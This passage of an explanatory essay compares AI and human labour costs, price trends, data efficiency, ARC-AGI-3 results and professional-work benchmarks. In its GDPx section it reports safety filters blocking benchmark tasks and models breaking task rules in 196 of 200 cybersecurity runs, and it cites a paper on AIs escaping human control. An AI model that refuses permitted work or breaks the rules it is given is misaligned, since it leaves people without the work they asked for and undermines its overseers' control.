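Ord called his evidence moderate, and it has clear weaknesses. It covers only a few models, all now old, and METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an earlier model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would cost about the same as the engineer per attempt and twice as much per success.

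A contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* suggests that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. An AI that can finish an eight-hour task may be worth more than one that can finish eight one-hour tasks, because nobody has to divide up the work and fit the pieces together. If so, hourly costs could rise for a while without making AI a worse purchase.

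Ord has also suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each equal stretch of a task. If so, according to *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. The next table is based on assumed costs of $5 per hour of task length for the agent and $120 an hour for a person.

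| Length of task | AI success rate | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $10 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $40 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 6.25% | $320 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $10,240 | $960 |

The AI costs one-twelfth as much as a human per completed one-hour task, but more than ten times as much per completed eight-hour task. Halving the AI's price would barely change the task length at which the two cost the same, but doubling the task length at which it succeeds half the time would cut its cost per completed eight-hour task to $640.

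Real success rates seem to fall more slowly than the table assumes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length squared the chance of success, 46% would fall to 21%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may keep the hardest long ones for themselves. *On economics of a s i agents* uses a slower decline and still finds that the cost of success grows faster than the length of the task. It also argues that the main cost of complex work is human checking, not computing.

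### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. In mid-August the figures were just over $600 and $7,000, according to an earlier post by OpenAI (2026). At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower.

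Much of the growth came from running more agents for longer. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. If that figure describes the same typical researcher, $2,400 buys about 46 hours of agent time at roughly $53 an hour. This rate can't be compared directly with a human hourly wage, because agents and humans get different amounts done in an hour. GLM 5.2 averaged 23 minutes on tasks that often took experts several hours, but an agent can run for an hour and produce nothing useful.

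OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its members. These answers suggest that the agents are very valuable to the staff who use them, though those staff do not pay the bills. The agents' work also takes up human time, since apparently finished assignments can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

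High spending on agents therefore does not show that AI is less efficient than people. A researcher who supervises dozens of hours of agent work a day may get more done per dollar than she could alone, and customers often buy more of something because it is good value. Comparing the efficiency of agents and people would require OpenAI to publish what the agents' successful work was worth, which is much harder to measure than the resources they used.

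### Whether AI is getting cheaper

A task that is too expensive for AI today may soon become affordable if prices fall quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a standard test by multiplying its price per token, a fragment of text it reads or writes, by the number of tokens it used. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

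The margins of error are wide. For a set of difficult science questions, the estimated yearly fall was a factor of 5.3, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For software engineering, the test closest to paid work, it was a factor of 4.7, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once because newer models use far more computation to gain the last few points. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much. This fits Ord's finding that models are expensive to run at the limit of what they can do.

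Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He estimated that the list price of a token, for models of equal capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A fall by a factor of five to ten would be 80% to 90%. He found no fall in the first seven months of 2026. The first version of the paper, in August, also reported a result for the price of a completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall.

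The studies disagree partly because Gundlach and colleagues mainly followed models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, while Zhu averaged over every model on sale, including those few buyers would choose. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest of the more capable models, their price per token still fell by only 57% a year. He also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about thirteen a year since 2023. His own figures for completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so he cannot use them to test it.

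The approach of Gundlach and colleagues is more relevant to automation, because a firm that wants a particular task done should care most about the cheapest system that can do it. Zhu's result is still a good reason not to extend their trend far into the future, especially as his data are more recent.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed trend in costs. Ord's figure for o3 is $350 an hour. If the cost of the same performance fell tenfold each year, it would drop below $120 in under six months, and at a fivefold annual fall it would take about eight months. If the cost fell by 40% a year, it would take just over two years, and longer still if the AI had to make up for the half of its attempts that fail.

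## Learning once and running many copies

The prices above are for using a trained model and leave out most of the cost of training it. AI compares worst with people in training, because a language model needs far more text than a person does to learn a language. But a developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies, while every new worker has to learn from the beginning.

### Words heard and tokens read

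Estimates of how many words people have heard or read by age 20 range from 30 million to 400 million, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives an average of about 350 million by college age. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, or 33,000 times as many as the average student has heard or read. At 238 words a minute, the usual adult speed for non-fiction, a person reading without stopping would need about 92,000 years to read that much.

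This ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Children hear language from people who respond to them, and they can see and touch what the words refer to, whereas a language model gets only the text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) therefore treats such comparisons as illustrative. Training also gives the model some knowledge of programming, case law and dozens of languages, a combination no student has, so 33,000 is not the ratio for learning any particular job.

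Children also get better at learning words as they go along. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say at several ages between 8 and 36 months. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If each word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. If a typical child has a 0.1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the chance at 24 months is about 61%.

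Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed around 1. He suggests that children use the words they know to work out new ones, and that their memory and processing speed improve as they grow. His evidence is a statistical fit, though, and parents' reports partly reflect how well a child can speak. Results from a model as small as GPT-2 also can't establish that learning never speeds up in larger ones.

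Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text that models need. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits training text to 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard or read by age 13, or to 10 million in some tracks. Wilcox (2025) reports that models in the first round learned robust grammar from a human-sized body of text, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries in the 2024 round that used more computation scored higher. One way to use more was to train on the same text many more times than a child would hear it.

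For 2025 the organisers allowed only about ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best entries changed the model's design or its training objective. Many entrants ordered the text to help the model learn, such as from easy to hard, but this was less effective. Models trained on both pictures and text generally scored lower than those trained on text alone. The set-up of that track may partly explain the lower scores, but adding pictures evidently does not reproduce whatever children gain from seeing the world.

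BabyLM models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Large language models have this ability, and it matters a great deal for paid work. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the entries this way but concluded that the models had seen too little data to do it reliably. They cite an earlier finding that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Some of the extra training data therefore goes towards making a system that later learns quickly.

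### Learning new games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how quickly a trained system learns something unfamiliar. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, and consists of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the score for each completed level at

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

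where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can calculate for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

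Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels weighted 1 to 5, and an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

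AI scores rose very fast during 2026.

| | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In the Standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Provider Adapter keeps that hidden reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session. OpenAI had argued for this kind of test in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's results. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the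 comparison fair.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different set-ups. In the same set-up, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The Provider Adapter seems the more natural choice for comparing Astra with people, though, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. With it, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

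The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 a game. The foundation stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with earlier versions of the benchmark, perhaps by accident. The private games differ from the published ones to make such training less useful.

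Even so, a system that needed tens of thousands of times as much text as a person to learn language needed only half as many moves as a person to learn a new game. This weakens Kokotajlo's data-efficiency objection for tasks a worker could pick up in an afternoon, but it has little bearing on jobs that take months or years to learn.

### Spreading the cost of training

Suppose it costs F to train a model and c to use it once. Over n uses, the average cost of each is

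F/n + c.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero. People have training costs too, but somebody has to pay them again for every worker.

Suppose it costs $200,000 to educate a tax adviser, who then prepares 20,000 tax returns over 40 years. Her education adds $10 to the cost of each return, and her time adds $100. A model that can do the same work costs $500 million to train and $5 per return to run.

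| Returns prepared | Advisers' careers | Cost per return, advisers | Cost per return, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | $110 | $25,005 |
| 2 million | 100 | $110 | $255 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | $110 | $30 |
| 200 million | 10,000 | $110 | $7.50 |

The model becomes cheaper after about 4.8 million returns, or 240 careers. It could learn very inefficiently and still be the better investment, because its owner pays to train it only once.

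But an adviser can use their education for 40 years, and AI models go out of date much sooner. If the developer replaces the model after one year, the model has to prepare all 4.8 million returns in that year for the developer to break even, which is as many as about 9,500 advisers prepare in a year. If the model is general-purpose, though, the developer can spread the $500 million over other kinds of work too.

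### How many copies the training hardware could run

A standard dense model with N parameters does about 2N FLOP to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as much, 6N per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. The number of tokens that the same amount of computation could generate afterwards is

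6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

The compute used to train a model could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. For Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. If training takes three months, or about 7.9 million seconds, the same hardware could generate 5.7 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 570,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, about twice as fast as an adult reads.

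The training data seems much smaller when divided among the copies. Each copy's share is 26 million tokens, or about 20 million words, fewer than some children hear by age three.

The calculation assumes that hardware is as efficient at generating text as at training, and that copies write all the time and read nothing. In practice, a model generates text one token at a time, and the processors are idle for much of that time while parameters load from memory. Agents also read a lot of documents, and long documents take up memory that other copies could have used. If the hardware is only a quarter as efficient at generating text as at training, and each copy reads three tokens for every one it writes, the number of copies falls by a factor of 16, to about 36,000. Many of those copies will also be working on attempts that fail.

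Other changes would raise the figure. If reinforcement learning doubles the total computation done in the same three months, the developer needs twice as much hardware, which could later run twice as many copies. The developer could also rent more computers than it used for training, if any are available.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a far higher estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thought the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI would also be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Running 570,000 copies for three months is equivalent to running about 140,000 for a year, so his figure is roughly two thousand times higher. His estimate implies that the future system he described would take far more computation to train, relative to running it, than Llama 3 did.

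Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once, so running tens of thousands of copies is already practical. That number is close to the reduced figure of 36,000, but the match is largely a coincidence, because the two factors of four are only illustrative and the hardware may be able to support more agents than were running.

Epoch AI argues in *Train Once, Deploy Many* that AI could have increasing returns to computing power. An owner who doubles her hardware can run twice as many copies of the same model, which roughly doubles output if there is enough work to do. Or she can use some of the extra hardware to train a better model, which improves every copy at once. A firm that doubles its staff doesn't improve its existing employees in this way.

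### Speed, constant operation and shared learning

Copies can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so 36,000 copies can put in the hours of about 150,000 employees. Whether a copy does as much in an hour as an employee depends on the task. GLM 5.2 worked much faster than the experts on office tasks, but it often failed.

Copying is also much faster than hiring. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts the decades it takes to raise an adult with the ease of copying and editing an AI system's code. The paper is mainly about AI systems that compete and escape human control, but the same speed would help a firm that needs a thousand extra advisers in the last week of the tax year and none the week after.

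Copies can share what they learn, too. When a tax rule changes, each human adviser has to read about it, while a developer can update one model and replace every copy. Copies can also pass written notes to each other and to other models. Agno, a company that sells software for building AI agents, had several models play the published ARC-AGI-3 games with notes from GPT-5.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% in one run and 89% in another. GPT-5.6 took 9,422 actions in a run that started without notes, and between 7,189 and 7,891 in three runs that apparently started with them.

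Notes are not always enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 50% with the same help, although Agno stopped that run early. The notes were also about the same games the models played. Such notes are useful to a firm that does the same work every week, but this result is not evidence that notes from one kind of work help with another.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same places. Suppose a firm asks n copies to estimate next year's sales and averages their answers. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is about as accurate as the average of

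n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies are worth two independent forecasters. Even with ρ = 0.1, they are worth only about ten.

Real models show this pattern, which is why rerunning GLM 5.2 on the same office tasks helped much less than independent attempts would have. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often this happens.

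Shared mistakes matter less when each copy works alone on its own task. Suppose human advisers and AI copies each prepare a million tax returns and get 2% wrong. The advisers' mistakes are scattered, while the copies may all misread one rule about rental income and get nearly every landlord's return wrong. This is worse for landlords, and a large enough group of identical mistakes could do damage that scattered ones would not. But once somebody notices the fault, the developer can correct it in every copy much faster than thousands of advisers can be retrained.

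Firms can also check AI work without using another copy. A program can test whether the figures on a tax return add up, much as Lean checks a mathematical proof, and a human reviewer makes mostly different mistakes from the AI's. But many kinds of work have no such program, and human review is expensive.

### Learning on the job

A new employee learns on the job where the files are, which customers pay late and what her manager dislikes. Catalini and colleagues write that developers freeze today's models at the end of training, so a copy that has worked at a firm for a year has the same parameters as on its first day. They expect continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from its work, to remove this limit soon.

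If developers keep training the model on new information, it tends to lose old knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all of its parameters, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. With their own method, which updates only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11% and the model learned the new facts equally well.

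This is a large improvement, though teaching a model a list of facts is much simpler than teaching it what a person learns from a year in an office. And if an 11% loss happened every month, the model would keep only about a quarter of its original score after a year (0.89^12).

The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and give the model a record of what has happened. Keeping its earlier reasoning raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, but those games take a person about 20 minutes at most. Someone who encounters 350 million words in 20 years takes in about 23 million tokens a year. A model that can consider a million tokens at once could hold about 16 days of that, and would have to summarise or look up the rest. It could easily miss something that seemed unimportant when it wrote the summary.

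Tasks with few examples remain a problem whichever method developers use. Nobody has a million records of how to rescue a particular failing company, and running more copies of a model would not create them. For routine work, though, copies can gather experience quickly. If a thousand copies each handle 50 customer complaints a day, together they handle more in a day than one employee would in several years. The developer still has to find out which complaints they handled well and put those lessons into the model.

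### The cost of working together

Running copies in parallel helps most when a job divides into independent parts. Suppose a project takes one worker 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are spent on steps that must happen one after another. A thousand equally fast copies could finish the other 900 hours of work in under an hour. The whole project would still take about 101 hours, and using a million copies would shorten that by less than an hour.

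Copies also have to tell each other what they are doing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, on tasks that included financial analysis, web browsing and planning. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a problem separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

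Mistakes also spread through teams. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working separately and unchecked amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work. Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The study used small teams of 2025 models, so the exact figures may not hold for later ones, but even with better models, some steps must be done in order.

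Human organisations have the same trouble, and they spend a great deal on managers and meetings. Copies may cope somewhat better because they can exchange long documents in seconds and do not have to learn how a new colleague thinks. But a human team includes people with different training, who may notice what the others miss.

The programming system that beat every contestant at the 2026 olympiad avoided most of these problems because it wrote its candidate programs separately and used the contest's own scores to choose among them. Few kinds of paid work offer such a quick and reliable way to pick the best attempt. But a firm with a million ordinary invoices to check can divide the work among copies without one, because each copy can check its own invoices independently.

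## How much paid work AI now does as well as professionals

Several groups have tested AI on professional work, and the results vary widely. In one 2025 test, the best model did at least as well as professionals on nearly half of the tasks. In a 2026 test, AI systems fully completed, on average, less than 1% of the hardest tasks. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the tasks and graded the results.

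### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), whose public tasks Zeinali and colleagues used to measure energy and cost, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work was digital.

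Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with some files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. At least three people reviewed each task.

An expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts judge each result. The judges could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

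Claude Opus 4.1's work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest score. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, an older model, scored 12.5%. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude, but Claude did better on layout and appearance. Employers care about appearance too, but they might care more about whether a spreadsheet's totals are right.

Ties count in AI's favour, so a score of 50% would not quite mean that AI had matched professionals. If two equally good accountants did the same tasks and judges called 10% of the comparisons a tie, each would win 45% and do "at least as well" in 55%. Epoch AI republishes GDPval scores and lists both wins alone and wins plus ties.

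Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the expert thought the AI's work was better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 loses 61% of comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, about one piece of work in 55 could do serious harm. Because of that risk, an employer might accept the subpar work but still refuse to use the system unsupervised.

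All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's models had been improving at a roughly steady rate. The newer GLM 5.2 had a success rate of about 58% on the public tasks, which suggests further progress. This is weaker evidence than the 47.6%, because Zeinali and colleagues relied on an AI judge.

### The Remote Labor Index

Freelancers sell whole projects, which tend to be longer and messier than GDPval's tasks. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 of these projects, collected from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio editing and data work. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work.

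Three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
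| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% |

The best score has risen about sixfold since launch. Some of the improvement may come from better agent software rather than better models, because some later entries used their developers' own software, such as OpenAI's Codex. Scale AI gives no margin of error, but if Fable 5 passed 38 of the 240 projects, its true rate on similar work could plausibly be between 12% and 21%.

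Scale AI found amateurish work in 46% of the early failures and missing or unfinished parts in 36%. Some agents produced corrupt files, and others drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The early successes were mostly in editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and collecting data.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. If Fable 5's 38 successes were all worth the median price of $200, they would total $7,600, or about 5% of the whole set's $144,000 value. If it succeeded on expensive projects as often as on cheap ones, its share of the value would be close to 16%. Scale AI also limited the agents to $30 of computing per project, which is very little for work worth $633 on average. A larger budget might raise the score.

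### Tests in which the AI has to find the information

A GDPval request contains the facts the AI needs or indicates where to look. A junior employee often has to work out which of several thousand files contains the relevant figure, and several newer tests require AI to do the same.

When AA-Briefcase launched, the best model fully solved only 3% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a private test, which makes it harder for developers to train on its tasks, even by accident.

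In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which tests AI on tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. Each task has a default time limit of eight hours. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The AI has to find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would.

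According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first on a new test of AI agents with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance. The test's eleven fields have equal weight, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine.

Opus cost $51.41 per task and Gemini $16.29. About one in eight or nine attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $430 with Opus and $150 with Gemini, not counting what a professional would charge to find it.

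Some of the failures were refusals, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have safety filters that block certain requests. This lowered their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of whether AI does what people intend). Astra comes first if those three fields are excluded. The filters matter to a customer who wants the work done now, but they make GDPx a poor measure of what the models could do without them.

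GDPx also tested whether models follow instructions while they work. According to Tamindir, the model broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity runs. A company would not keep a security contractor who broke rules that often, even if the results were good.

The 12% is not an estimate of the share of paid work that AI can do. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI's early revenue to come from fields where the most capable models pay off fastest. SemiAnalysis also gives a test of whether AI can improve itself as much weight as all of law, although far more people are paid to practise law than to do AI research.

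Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work in a similar way. The agent must check a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, satisfying at least 95% of the marking criteria in 10.8% of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. Surge sells training data to AI developers, as do the 14 companies that wrote the tasks for GDPx. Such companies have a commercial reason to look for work that current models do badly. The models did fail these tasks, but tasks chosen for this reason may be harder than a typical day's work.

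Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a broader test with the help of more than 250 industry experts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, all with verifiable results. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Sun said the team wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The agents completed about one task in four.

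On average, AI systems fully completed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks. This average covers many combinations of model and agent software, so the best combination may have done better. A system that failed all of these tasks could still do a great deal of ordinary office work, but it would have trouble meeting a standard of "almost all" tasks if many professionals regularly do work this difficult.

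### OpenAI's research tasks

According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, the figure was 46%. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company also built the agents and chose what to count. Completing a task without help doesn't show that an agent did it as well as a researcher would, because nobody compared the agents' work with a person's on the same task.

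The results by type of work are more informative than the overall figures. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. From August to October they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. If a project needed both a monitoring task and a task writing software to run models, and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish it without help only about 20% of the time. So AI can do many of the tasks in an occupation well before it can do the whole job.

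### Why the scores differ so much

| | Where the information is | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the request and its files | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | In the brief and its files | At least as good as a freelancer's work | 15.8% |
| GDPx | Among up to thousands of files | Passing the task | 12% |
| DAYJOB | In a client's records | Meeting 95% of the criteria | 10.8% |
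| AA-Briefcase | Among thousands of emails and files | Meeting every requirement | 3% |

Scores are lower on tests where the AI has to find its own information, but those tests also differ from GDPval in other ways. Patwardhan and colleagues isolated the effect by cutting GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is good evidence that clear instructions account for part of GDPval's high scores, at least with a model from 2025.

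How well an AI system appears to perform can depend heavily on the pass mark. Suppose each task has 20 requirements and a system has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average. If it has to meet at least 19 of the 20, it passes 39% of tasks, and if it has to meet all 20, it passes 12%.

A strict pass mark also lowers people's scores. A professional with a 97% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all 20 only 54% of the time. To find out whether AI outperforms professionals on AA-Briefcase or GDPx, researchers would need to give professionals the same files, the same deadline and the same marking scheme. If professionals fully solved 20% of AA-Briefcase's tasks, the AI's score of 3% would trail theirs by far less than it trails 100%.

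GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem by comparing AI with a professional's actual work. But a second professional would not score 100% either, because the first one's work would often be better. An automation rate of 15.8% should probably be compared with the roughly 50% or 60% that another competent freelancer might achieve.

Longer tasks are harder for AI. On GDPval, the models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their scores fell steadily as the tasks got longer. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task, which probably explains some of the difference between scores on the two benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index projects also involve more animation, 3D design and other visual work, so length can't be the only reason.

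The choice of judge matters most when AI rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge recognises all good work but passes 10% of bad work. If the true success rate is 50%, the judge reports 55%. If the true rate is 5%, the judge reports 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate. An AI judge that is good enough for GDPval could therefore be badly misleading on the Remote Labor Index, where most of AI's work fails. Scale AI uses only human reviewers for the index because it thinks automated systems cannot yet judge such a mixture of drawings, videos and 3D models.

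Human judges disagree as well. Two experts gave the same verdict on GDPval work 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated judge agreed with experts 66% of the time. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but only 2.5% of projects passed. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. The high agreement is therefore little evidence that reviewers could agree on which projects succeeded.

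### Coverage across occupations

The 44 occupations in GDPval are fewer than 5% of those in the US government's O\*NET catalogue, but they account for a much larger share of wages because OpenAI chose ones with high total pay. AI researchers have also concentrated their benchmarks on subjects close to their own work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about 40% of benchmark effort goes to topics such as mathematics and programming, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

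Wan and colleagues tried to cover all 1,016 occupations and their 18,796 tasks. Hiring professionals to do every task would have been far too expensive, so the researchers had a language model simulate a worker with access to a chatbot. For each task, the model listed the steps and estimated how long each one takes and how much of that time the chatbot would save. The researchers ran the simulation three times per task and used the median.

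One of the tasks is taking reservations at a restaurant. An earlier method, which asks a language model to rate a task against a general description of what AI can do, estimated that AI saves 80% to 100% of the time the task takes. In the simulation, the host also has to update the waiting list and call people when a table becomes free. A chatbot with no connection to the phone or the booking system hardly helps with that, so the estimate fell to 0% to 25%.

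The simulation suggests that in 46.6% of occupations, a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. The earlier method gives 68.7%. Neither figure is comparable to an automation rate. An architect who uses AI to summarise contract clauses and write up notes from phone calls may save a quarter of her time on a task, but she still does the rest, and nobody has shown that AI could do that part as well as she does.

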